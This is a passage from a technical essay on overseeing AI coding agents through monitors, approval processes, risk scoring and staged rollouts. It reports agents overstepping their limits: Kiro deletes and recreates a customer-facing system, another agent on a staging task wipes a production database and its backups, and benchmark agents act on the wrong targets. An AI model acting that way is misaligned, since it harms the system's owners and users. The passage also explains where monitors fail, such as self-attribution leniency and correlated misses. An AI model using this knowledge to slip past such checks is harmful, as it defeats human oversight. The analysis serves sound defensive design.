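where k is the number of judges. With nine judges and r = 0.39, the result is 2.2. However many judges join, it can't exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. A later study with 32 judges, Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, still found only about two effective votes on this measure. Kohli's panel, deciding by majority, did no better than its best single member on any of the three sets, apart from a lead of 0.2 points on one that is within the noise.

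With correlations of this size, two monitors that each catch 83% would together catch about 92%. That is well below the 97% they would catch if their misses were independent, but it would still halve the misses of a single monitor. The estimate is rough because judging sentences is a different task from judging agents' actions, and ambiguous sentences may have made the models look more alike than they would on clear cases.

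*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closer to code review. It used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In a new session, the same Claude model found 56 of the errors. GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude had also found. Together they found 85 (57%), whereas two Claude sessions found 64 (43%). The counts for the mixed pair give an r of about 0.31, close to Kohli's range. Independent reviewers with the same catch rates would have found 64% of the errors.

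The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is the better reviewer, rather than because the two reviewers are different models. On the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance. The counts are also uncertain because a program matched findings to errors by location and keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand.

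A weaker model can be a better partner for the best model than the second-best one. Li and colleagues started with panels of the most accurate judges and replaced at most two members. The judges they removed ranked in the top six for accuracy, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. The panels' accuracy still rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the strong judges had largely duplicated one another.

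A monitor may also overrate an agent that resembles it. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct ones and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time, but a more accurate Llama model only 67% of the time. The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Newer monitors should catch more on their own, but a second monitor may then catch a smaller share of what the first one misses.

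### Giving the second reviewer something different

A model judges an action more leniently when the action appears in the conversation as its own earlier work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by asking them to judge an action either in the same conversation or in a new one. In a test on code patches, a model rated a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time in a new conversation, but 89% of the time when it wrote and rated each patch in the same response. Just telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so an instruction to be impartial is unlikely to fix this. Longer reasoning didn't consistently help either.

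Most published tests of monitors use actions that another system produced, and Khullar and colleagues found that monitors show little or no leniency toward those. Such tests would therefore make an agent look better at checking its own actions than it is. A separate reviewer with its own conversation, like the one in Codex, avoids this problem.

A new conversation doesn't supply missing facts, however. In the "cancel my job" case, two models from different companies could both read the request and the command without finding out who owned the job. A simple program could look up the owner for them, and its mistakes would have little to do with how a model interprets the user's words.

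By the formula, if a monitor catches 83% of harmful actions, adding a second 83% monitor whose misses have a 0.5 correlation with the first's raises the total to 90%. Adding a cruder check that catches only 60%, but whose misses are independent of the first monitor's, raises it to 93%. Any independent check that catches more than about 42% would add more than the second monitor does. A team choosing a second check should therefore first ask what the existing one can't detect.

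What the second reviewer is allowed to do also matters. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote solutions to 116 programming problems and another reviewed them without running any code. The reviewer then submitted either the original or a rewrite as the final version.

| Writer | No review | Claude Opus 4.7 reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
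| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

The percentages are the share of solutions that passed hidden tests. GPT-5.5 made Claude's work worse, because it repaired 3 faulty solutions but broke 13 good ones. A reviewer that could only object would not have broken them. It might have raised 13 false alarms, but the author could have answered them.

### When everyone is responsible

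People are less likely to act on a problem when others could act instead, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in teams of AI agents.

In the main task, the agents built a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The researchers compared one agent working alone with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers.

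The teams' programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agents' programs did. The share was 59 percentage points lower with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and about 35 points lower with two Opus models. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less.

Agents in teams tended to finish their own part and leave the program as a whole to someone else. The teams less often tested the complete program on real data, noticed that it would harm patients, or tried to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis covering all five models, these three behaviors accounted for 84% of the gap. They accounted for less of the gap in a second task, building a news recommender.

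Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether they were dedicated reviewers, programmers reviewing one another, or the manager. Nor did telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety wasn't enough either. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, worked better, though not for every model. Combining a safety lead with a written statement of the safety requirements worked most reliably.

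Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the "safer" programs were also more expensive, so the study partly tested the models' priorities. The finding about reviewers is still a warning for anyone who plans to have a second agent review the first one's work. If each reviewer looks at one piece, nobody may check what the pieces do together. A reviewer needs a specific duty, such as confirming that a deletion affects only the user's own files. An approval request should go to one named person, not a group whose members can each assume another will read it.

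### The Kiro outage

An incident at Amazon shows how a two-person rule can lapse when an agent does the work. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes a *Financial Times* report from February 2026, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. In December 2025, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that customers use. Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated the agent as an extension of its operator and gave it the same permissions. The engineers didn't need the second person's approval that such changes normally require.

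Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro requests authorization before every action by default. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

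The two sides disagree about blame more than about what happened. In its statement, Amazon doesn't dispute that Kiro was involved or that the change went ahead without a second approval. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But by default Kiro asks the engineer using it for authorization, so that request wouldn't have brought in a second person. We don't know whether a colleague would have stopped the deletion, though deleting a live system is easier to recognize as dangerous than deleting a branch with a misleading name.

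If an agent works under its operator's identity, the approval system can't distinguish their changes, and the agent gets any exemption the operator has. Giving the agent its own identity solves this, but an engineer could then approve a change that they told the agent to write. The engineer is "someone other than the author", so this would satisfy the wording of a two-person rule with only one person involved. The rule should therefore treat an agent and its operator as one party and require approval from somebody else.

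It also helps to require approval for an action regardless of who or what takes it. Google's reliability engineers aim to remove people's direct access to production, so that every change goes through tools that can require approval from several people. An agent that has to use the same tools can't skip the second approval, even if its operator could.

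## Deciding which actions need approval

If every agent action needed a second approval, people would soon be clicking through hundreds of prompts again. Operations teams have long had a similar problem with changes made by people. They sort changes before review, so that routine ones go through quickly and risky ones get more attention.

### Standard, normal and emergency changes

Companies that follow ITIL, a widely used set of practices for running computer systems, usually sort changes into three types.

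- A standard change is routine and low-risk, such as replacing a failed disk. Someone approves the procedure once, and staff can then follow it without asking again.
- A normal change, such as moving a customer database to a new version, needs its own assessment and approval before it goes ahead.
- An emergency change can't wait for the usual process, for example because it would end an outage. A smaller group approves it quickly, and the team completes the documentation afterward.

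Standard changes save the most time, but the approval covers only the procedure that someone reviewed. A permission rule that allows every Python command approves the whole tool, so an agent can use it to run procedures that no one has reviewed.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's stricter rules for changes that software writes. If a program makes the same edit throughout the codebase by fixed rules, reviewers can approve the program once, and its changes skip individual review. If a language model writes the edits, each one must pass a risk-score check and an AI review, because the model's output varies. An AI job that runs repeatedly from a saved prompt can merge changes without human review only if it caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and people rejected or reversed few of its changes. Meta also caps how many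 changes each job can merge in a day.

Changes that this system reviewed caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes. But the system favors low-risk changes, which could explain much of the difference.

An agent's commands vary in the same way as a model's edits, so a company should pre-approve only narrow jobs, with limits that a program can check every time.

### What a change request states

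A normal change starts with a written request. Forms differ between companies, but an approver needs four facts:

- **Target:** the exact systems or objects that will change, and whether they are in a test environment or in production.
- **Scope:** how far the change goes, and what it leaves alone.
- **Expected effect:** what will be different afterward, in terms that someone can check.
- **Way back:** how to restore the old state, how long that takes, and when it stops being possible.

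A permission prompt often shows little more than the command. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported incident at PocketOS, a company whose system was relied on by car-rental businesses. An agent with a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, deleted the company's production database and its backups. A request that named the environment would have let a reviewer notice that the target didn't match the task. If the request had also asked how to undo the action, the agent would have had trouble answering, since the deletion removed the backups too.

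### What approval boards add

Many organizations send significant changes to a change advisory board, a group from outside the team that approves or rejects them. *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019), a report from Google Cloud's DORA research program, examined whether this helps by surveying almost 1,000 people who build and run software.

Respondents reported how often their organization released its main application, how long a change took to reach production, how long it took to recover from a failure, and what percentage of changes caused a failure that needed fixing. DORA used these four measures to sort respondents into elite, high, medium and low performers, then compared the groups' approval processes.

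DORA's survey respondents were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers if significant changes needed approval from an outside board or a senior manager. DORA found no evidence that such approval was associated with lower failure rates. The data also supported its hypothesis that extra approvals slow delivery, so teams release larger batches less often, and these larger batches fail more.

Two of the four measures concern speed, so a slow approval process makes an organization look worse even if its changes rarely fail. Respondents also estimated their own failure rates, and a survey can't establish cause. DORA notes that organizations often add approvals after releases go wrong. If boards are most common where systems are already fragile, they could prevent some failures and still be associated with average or poor records. The survey is therefore better evidence that boards are slow than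 that they don't prevent failures.

DORA recommends that colleagues review each change during development, while automated tests and monitoring catch bad changes early. Automation can also set limits that no reviewer can waive, such as a block on any change that would raise storage costs above a threshold. Boards would help teams coordinate and weigh business risks instead of judging individual changes.

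DORA notes that people far from a change may not understand its implications. It also warns against putting every change through the same process, because reviewers then lack time for the changes that need concentration.

### Scoring changes by risk

Some companies decide which changes need concentrated review by using a model to predict how likely each one is to cause trouble. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's "diff risk score", which estimates the chance that a change will cause a severe fault for users.

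Meta built the score for code freezes, periods such as holidays when it limits changes to its systems. Experts used to list risky folders, and a freeze blocked every change to them, including harmless edits to comments. Meta replaced the list with a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns about a dozen features of a change into a probability. The features include how many files the change touches, whether those files caused earlier faults, whether they belong to a critical service, and how experienced the author is.

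Meta holds back the riskiest 5% of changes on weekends and the riskiest 50% at times like Black Friday. Someone whose change is held can wait, revise it to lower its risk score, or ask a manager to let it through.

Abreu and colleagues tested several models on 181,052 code changes from July to October 2023, including 305 severe faults. The best was a language model trained on Meta's past code changes and on which of them caused faults.

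| Share of changes held back | Faults caught by the regression | Faults caught by the language model | Held changes per fault caught (language model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 113 |
| 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 140 |
| 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 335 |

When the language model scores changes by risk, holding the riskiest 10% instead of the riskiest 5% catches about 49 more faults, or one for every 185 extra changes held. Going from 10% to 50% catches 141 more, but only one for every 514 extra changes. Random selection would catch one for every 594, so beyond the riskiest 10% the model's score does little better than chance on average.

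"Caught" here only means that the model would have held the change, and someone would still have to find the fault. If Meta held back 10% of changes and a closer review found 60% of the faults in them, the review would stop about 25% of all severe faults (0.423 × 0.6, using the coverage formula from section one).

The score has since improved. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon Prime Video, found that code complexity predicted risk much better than the number of lines added or deleted. Short changes can be dangerous, and this is even more true of shell commands.

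Most companies would struggle to train such a score for agent actions. Meta's training data contained 1,981 severe faults, and few companies have recorded anywhere near that many agent accidents. Until they have, they will need to sort actions by rules.

### Amazon's 90-day reset

In March 2026, Amazon tightened its rules after several outages of its retail website. NDTV, relaying a *Business Insider* report on internal documents, describes two of the outages. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, which led to about 120,000 lost orders. On March 5, a change that had skipped the formal documentation and approval process led to 6.3 million lost orders.

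The response was a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems whose failure could directly affect customers. Engineers had to get two people to review each change, document it in an internal approval tool, and use an automated system that enforces the company's reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction".

AI's role in the outages is disputed. A briefing note for a staff meeting mentioned a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to a *Financial Times* report carried by Ars Technica as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) adds that the *Financial Times* saw two versions of the note, and that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents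 involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed user error, and said its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

The accounts also differ over the new rules. The *Financial Times* reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes, while Amazon said it had introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Amazon's statement contradicts the reported sign-off by senior engineers but not the reset, which applies to every change to 335 systems, whether or not AI was involved.

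Sorting changes by system seems better than sorting them by whether AI wrote the code. By Amazon's account, a rule that applied only to AI-written code would have missed the engineer who acted on bad AI advice. The reset also goes against DORA's warning about adding approvals after failures, though limiting it to critical systems for 90 days should reduce the harm. A second reviewer can't catch a change that skips review, as happened in the March 5 outage, so Amazon also has to make the process hard to bypass.

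### Sorting by reversibility and blast radius

The tool an agent uses is a poor guide to how dangerous its action is. With Git, the program that manages versions of code, an agent can list old changes, delete a branch on the user's machine, or overwrite the team's shared history. An agent can also get the same result with a different tool, as in the stress test of auto mode.

Two questions about the effect are more useful: can someone undo it, and who else would it affect?

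| | Easy to undo | Hard or impossible to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Affects only the user's own work | Run it and keep a log | Ask the user, or save a copy first |
| Affects other people or live systems | Let a monitor decide, within limits set in advance | Ask a named person who knows the affected system |

This could greatly reduce the number of prompts. As mentioned earlier, Anthropic roughly estimated that 0.8% of agents' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would send a person about four requests, which is few enough to read, plus any that the monitor passed on.

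A program should classify actions where it can, using facts such as whether a backup exists, who owns the object, and whether the system is in production. If the program can't establish these facts, it should assume that the action is hard to undo and affects others. The agent shouldn't classify its own actions, because agents seem to pay little attention to how much damage their actions could do.

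### What agents do with a vague request

The evidence for that comes from UnderSpecBench, the benchmark in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*. It contains 69 kinds of operations task, such as deleting stale branches or restarting a service, each based on a documented incident, security flaw or tool behavior. Each task has 32 versions of the request, for a total of 2,208. Within a task, the environment and the correct action stay the same, but the requests vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how precisely they identify the target, and how widely a mistake would spread.

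Five combinations of coding agent and model then carried out the tasks with no permission prompts. A program compared the environment before and after each run to see whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than necessary.

In runs where the agents acted, they crossed at least one of these boundaries 55.8% to 67.8% of the time, depending on the combination. The paper's abstract describes this range as a share of all runs, but the agents often stopped without acting, and the share of all runs was 27.0% to 46.3%.

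Accuracy fell most when the request left the target unclear. When the request named the target exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which an agent acted were fully correct. When it described the target most vaguely, 8.6% were fully correct, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1%. Unclear intent had a smaller effect, lowering the share of correct runs from 50.9% to 29.4%.

Greater potential damage barely changed how often agents acted, from 65.5% of runs when the request described a contained system to 64.0% when it described a shared or production one. Only the wording of the request changed, so an agent that relied on what it found in the environment would also have acted at similar rates. Still, a careful engineer would probably hesitate on reading the word "production".

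Agents also went too far more often on systems that control many others. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% on infrastructure and monitoring tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the other seven categories. Changing a routing rule, for instance, can redirect traffic for services the user never mentioned.

Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification in about 40% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. OpenAI's Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside the Codex coding agent, but in 10.5% inside OpenCode, another coding agent. Ji, Zhang and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model a dedicated tool for it.

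The rates come from a deliberately difficult test, and two of the three models were small, so stronger models may guess less often. Real operators also have context that could identify the target. Whatever the exact rates, a request should specify its target before anyone approves it.

### Making "clean up old branches" approvable

The request "clean up old branches" from section one doesn't specify whether the branches are on the user's machine or the shared server, how old they must be, or whether colleagues' branches count. The user can answer these questions in a few seconds.

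Suppose the user replies that they mean their own branches on the server, if their work is already in the main codebase and nobody has changed them for 90 days. The agent can now search without changing anything. In this invented example, the server has 43 branches, of which 12 are old enough. Seven of those meet all the conditions, three belong to colleagues, and two contain work that nobody has merged. The agent can then submit this request:

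| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Seven branches on the shared server, listed by full name with the owner, date and ID of the last commit |
| Scope | Only these seven; the request leaves out three that belong to colleagues and two with unmerged work |
| Expected effect | The server goes from 43 branches to 36, and the main codebase stays the same |
| Way back | A saved list of commit IDs, from which one command per branch can restore it while a copy of the commit exists |
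| Approver | The user, who owns all seven |

Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single prompts, so they may read a request like this more closely than a bare delete command. A program, not the agent, should fill in the owners and dates.

The command has to match the request, so it should name all seven branches. A search pattern could also match a branch that someone creates after the approval. Git can also block the deletion of a branch that has changed since the agent recorded its commit ID. Afterward, a program can check that the seven branches are gone and the other 36 remain.

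If the user makes the same request every month, the team could turn it into a standard change. The agent could then delete up to 20 of the user's own merged branches a day without asking, if a program first confirmed that each branch belonged to the user, was old enough and had been merged. Deleting any other branch would need a new request.

### Emergencies and hurried patches

During an outage, even a good approval process costs time. Waiting for a check makes sense if

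chance of harm × catch rate × cost of the harm > cost of the delay.

Suppose an outage costs $10,000 an hour and a review takes half an hour, so the delay costs $5,000. If a proposed fix has a 5% chance of doing $1 million of damage, and the reviewer would catch 60% of such mistakes, the review saves an average of $30,000, so the team should wait for it. If the chance of damage is only 0.5%, the review saves an average of $3,000, so the team should apply the fix immediately and review it afterward.

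Security patches are harder to judge, because attackers may exploit a known flaw while the team waits. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that organizations were racing to patch flaws that AI tools had found, and that the patching had caused some outages and delays. One set of flaws, made public in October, was in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

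Only the NSA outage has a clear link to that rush. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems had "not come back up" after the PHP patching, including at the NSA. But the agency said the network went down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, which doesn't suggest haste. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were connected or came from a cyberattack.

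DORA advises making the normal process fast enough for emergencies. This is easier with agents in one respect, because a monitor that decides in seconds adds almost no delay, so urgency is rarely a reason to turn it off. Even during an outage, an agent can also include a few lines in its request stating the action's target and how to undo it.

A person should decide whether there is an emergency, because an agent trying to finish a task could treat any obstacle as one. Any extra permissions should cover only the affected system and expire after a set time. An engineer's agent shouldn't inherit them automatically in the way Kiro did.

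## Staged rollouts

Some harmful changes will get past any approval process. A staged rollout limits the damage by releasing a change to a small part of the system first and continuing only if the team finds no problems there. Amazon's pipeline, for example, updates "one box" before whole regions. The same method can limit the damage from an agent's mistakes if the team can split the action into parts and the harm shows quickly.

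### How a canary release works

Engineers call the part of a system that receives a change first the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect poisonous gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from its guidance on running large services, describes a process with roughly five steps:

1. Choose a small group of machines or users, or a small share of requests.
2. Release the new version to that group only.
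3. Compare the group with a control group that still runs the old version.
4. Wait until there is enough data to judge.
5. Widen the release to a larger group and repeat, or roll it back.

In Google's example, a new version of a web service fails 20% of the requests it receives. The overall error rate is 20% if the new version gets all the traffic, but only 1% if it gets 5% of the traffic. An engineer could mistake 1% for ordinary noise, so the monitoring has to count errors separately for the canary and the control group.

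The canary and control groups need to run at the same time, because a team that compares Monday's new version with Sunday's old one may mistake the start of the working week for a fault. In *Canary analysis*, Davidovich and Chamley also advise against using machines that have been running for a while as the control group, because they differ from newly started machines in ways that affect their behavior, such as having full caches. It is fairer to compare the canary with fresh copies of the old version started at the same time.

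### Size, duration and metrics

A larger canary collects evidence faster but exposes more people to any faults in the release. *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* (Dauginis and Chen) gives an example from CloudKitchens, which processes food orders. At 1,000 orders a minute, a bad release to 5% of traffic could affect 150 customers even if the company rolled it back within three minutes. The exposure was greater for services that ran on only two machines, because adding one canary machine and one comparison machine sent a quarter of all traffic to the new code. The company now sets the canary's share of traffic directly, whatever the number of machines.

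Waiting longer reveals more faults but delays good changes. Google's automated system needs at least five minutes of data, while Davidovich and Chamley recommend at least 50 measurements of each metric, which can take hours. A release at a quiet hour affects fewer people, but Google warns that performance faults typically appear only under heavy load.

Then the team has to decide what to measure and what limits to set. Google suggests using at most a dozen metrics, chosen for how well they indicate problems users would notice. Strict limits on a metric cause false alarms, which lead engineers to ignore the canary, while loose limits let bad releases through. The team can check for crashes and failed requests in a small first stage, then add subtler measures that need more data in larger stages.

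### How many operations it takes to see a failure

Suppose each operation fails with probability p, independently of the others. All n operations succeed with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

A canary has to run about 3/p operations to have a 95% chance of showing a failure that occurs with probability p per operation. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 operations, that is about 3,000 operations. A canary that stops after 100 has less than a 10% chance of showing it.

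One failure during a staged rollout shows that the new version is worse only if the old version never fails in the same way. If the old version fails once in 1,000 operations and the new one fails twice, a team needs about 23,500 operations with each version for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

To see how many failures a 1% canary prevents, suppose a service handles a million requests an hour. A new version fails one request in 1,000, and engineers need half an hour to roll it back once they have evidence of the problem.

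| | Release to everyone | 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| Time to reach 3,000 requests | 11 seconds | 18 minutes |
| Average failures by then | 3 | 3 |
| Average failures during the rollback | 500 | 5 |

The canary prevents nearly 500 failures because the fault spreads little while people react. It doesn't reduce the number of failures needed to notice the fault.

The same canary is nearly useless for catching rare faults. If the new version fails once in a million requests, sending it 1% of traffic for an hour has a 1% chance of revealing the fault. Raising that chance to 95% would take more than 12 days.

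A short canary can't catch delayed harm, however large the canary is. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a case at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, in which machines crashed 24 to 72 hours after an update. The update's script had missed one version of the hardware. According to Microsoft Azure, some faults take several days to appear.

### How well canaries work in practice

Microsoft built Gandalf to stop bad releases at Azure, which has more than 300 releases every day. When a fault occurs on a machine, Gandalf counts it as a vote against every component deployed to that machine shortly before. Faults that came before an update count in that update's favor. Recent updates get more blame than older ones. A second model determines whether the damage is large enough to stop the release. A fast check covers the hour after each update, and a slower one covers 30 days.

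For releases to the machines that host customers' software, Li and colleagues report that Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in 2018 and that 92.4% of its alarms were correct. They also report 100% recall, meaning that no high-impact outage came from a bad release. This figure excludes any smaller faults that Gandalf missed.

Gandalf raised 39 alarms in more than 1,200 releases of the services that customers use to manage their machines. Two were false, for the reported precision of 94.9%. It also missed two bad releases, so its catch rate by the usual definition was 37 of 39, or 95%. The paper reports 99.8%, a figure apparently calculated over all releases rather than only the bad ones. With so few bad releases, the true catch rate could be from about 83% to 99%.

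A count of misses is also accurate only if engineers trace each fault to the right release. In one case, a faulty update deleted an important folder, but nothing failed at first. Machines began to fail when a later update tried to use the folder, and Gandalf attributed the failures to the later update. A deletion by an agent could easily lead to the same mistake.

Google's Canary Analysis Service checks hundreds of thousands of changes a day and returns a pass or fail for each. Davidovič and Beyer (2018), in *Canary Analysis Service*, estimate that it has probably prevented hundreds of serious outages. They add that groups at Google that don't use the service have noticeably more serious outages, though those groups may differ in other ways. The team considered deliberately ignoring some of the system's warnings to measure how much harm the system prevented, but outages vary too much in severity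 for that to give a clear answer. Instead, the team looked through reports of large outages for ones the system could have prevented but didn't.

Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users notice. Davidovich and Chamley report this estimate in an article promoting Google's release tools, but don't explain how Waze made it. In the third quarter of 2025, canaries at CloudKitchens blocked more than 1,100 releases that the company judged to be bad. Together with Google's experience, these figures are strong evidence that canaries stop many faults that reviews and tests have missed, though neither figure measures the share of faults that canaries catch.

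People can still overrule a correct warning. An Azure team dismissed Gandalf's first warning about a release as irrelevant and bypassed it. Gandalf flagged the release again at the next stage, and the team then found a real fault. At Google, users have ignored a failed canary and released broken software. Google's system also learns what is normal from experience, so it eventually stops flagging a dangerous release if someone keeps retrying it.

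### Changes that skipped the stages

Four large outages in 2024 and 2025 occurred at companies that already staged their software releases. Each time, a different kind of change reached every machine at once.

| Outage | What the company released in stages | What went everywhere at once |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Its security program | Data describing new kinds of attack |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | New code for checking customers' quotas | Policy data that made the code run |
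| Cloudflare, November 2025 | A change to database permissions | A data file generated from the database |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A larger memory buffer | A setting that turned off a test tool |

CrowdStrike tested new versions of its security program on its own staff and then on early adopters. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the data that told the program what to look for did not go through these stages. The data format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20. Earlier data files accepted any value in the last field, so the program never had to read it. A file released on July 19 required a specific value there, and Windows machines crashed when the program tried to read it. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many machines had already crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that by July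 29 the number of Windows machines online with the program was back to about 99% of its level before the update. According to the same report, such data now goes to a canary group first.

At Google Cloud, the faulty code did go through a region-by-region rollout. According to Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), which reprints Google's incident report, the code ran only when a certain kind of policy appeared, and none did during the rollout. In the formula above, n was zero, so the chance of seeing the failure was zero. On June 12, someone added a policy with blank fields. Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and the code crashed in every region. Engineers had a switch ready to turn the code off, but using it everywhere took 40 minutes, and the largest region needed up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

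On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, was gradually changing permissions in a database (Cloudflare, 2025). The change caused a query to return duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a file used to detect bots. Cloudflare's systems regenerated that file every five minutes and sent it to the whole network, where it exceeded a size limit and crashed the software that handles traffic. Because only part of the database had the change at first, good and bad files alternated. The network kept recovering and failing again, and engineers suspected an attack. Staging the permissions change made the fault harder to diagnose because the file it affected still went to the whole network at once.

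On December 5, while working on a security fix, Cloudflare engineers noticed that an internal test tool couldn't handle the larger buffer they were rolling out. They turned the tool off through a system that updates every server within seconds. The change triggered an old bug, causing about 25 minutes of errors for customers who accounted for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic (Cloudflare, 2025). The company had begun fixing the update system after the November outage but hadn't finished. In 2026, Cloudflare announced a tool that releases settings and data files gradually, checks the network's health and automatically reverses bad changes.

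Speed was part of the reason for these shortcuts. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both send out some data quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. But turning off a test tool wasn't urgent, and even urgent data can go to a small group of machines a few minutes before the rest.

The checks that enforce a staged rollout also have to work. Google Cloud's *Google Compute Engine (GCE) issue impacting multiple dependent GCP services across zones* (2025) describes a setting that spread too fast because these checks failed to run. The resulting disruption lasted nearly nine hours.

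This matters for agents because much of what controls an agent is data or settings, including its prompt, its permission rules and the instructions for its monitor. A company could stage a new version of the agent program and still send a bad permission rule to every developer at once. Changes to a monitor need staging too. In February 2026, a new setting in the safety filter for Google's Gemini models caused nearly two hours of errors, according to Google Cloud.

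### Staging a new model or prompt

To stage a new model or prompt, a company gives it to some users while the others keep the old one. Published accounts of companies doing this with agents are scarce, and the clearest one is about changes that caused problems. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code's prompt to write shorter answers, then reversed the change four days later because code quality had dropped. The Decoder reports that a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in quality. Two other changes had also made the product worse, each for different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a vague decline. Google advises running one canary (a partial release of a change) at a time for a similar reason.

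Anthropic's internal use of the product hadn't revealed the problems. According to InfoQ (2026), employees were using different versions than the public was, and one of the faults affected only old sessions. Anthropic now plans to have more staff use the public version and to release such changes gradually, with a waiting period.

Detecting a small drop in quality takes a lot of data. If an agent's success rate fell from 80% to 77%, a company would need about 2,900 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

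Rare harm is even harder to detect. Suppose a company has 100 developers who each run ten sessions a day, and a new model does serious damage in one session in 1,000. A 5% canary would cover 50 sessions a day, so the company would need 60 days to have a 95% chance of seeing one case. A company of this size should use a larger canary and also count more frequent warning signs, such as actions that the monitor blocks or that users reverse. These counts can mislead, because a new model that phrases its commands differently might be blocked less often without being any safer.

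The two groups can also affect each other. If the new model deletes a branch that several developers share, the errors may appear in the sessions of people who still have the old model. Assigning each team to a single version would keep more of the harm within the new model's group, where the comparison can measure it.

### Staging wider permissions

A team that wants to let its agent delete merged branches without asking can first record what the new rule would allow while people continue to decide. Engineers do something similar when they copy live requests to a new version of a service and discard its responses. Davidovich and Chamley also suggest running a new canary check for a while before letting it block anything.

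The team should first look at actions that the rule would allow but a person refused. Agreement between the rule and the person is weaker evidence, since people approve most of what an agent proposes and often miss the dangerous cases. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the actions that both would allow to find out who owned each branch and whether anyone still needed it.

If the sample looks good, the rule can take effect in one project, then in several, then everywhere. Each step needs a real test, because the agent may behave differently once it no longer has to ask. For example, it might delete branches in the middle of other tasks.

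A clean record puts an upper limit on the likely rate of harm but can't show that the rate is zero. After 3,000 deletions without harm, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful. If the company's agents make 100,000 such deletions a year, up to about 100 could still be harmful. The record also applies only to the model and prompt that produced it, so when either changes, the team should go back to a smaller group.

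### Splitting up 2,000 deletions

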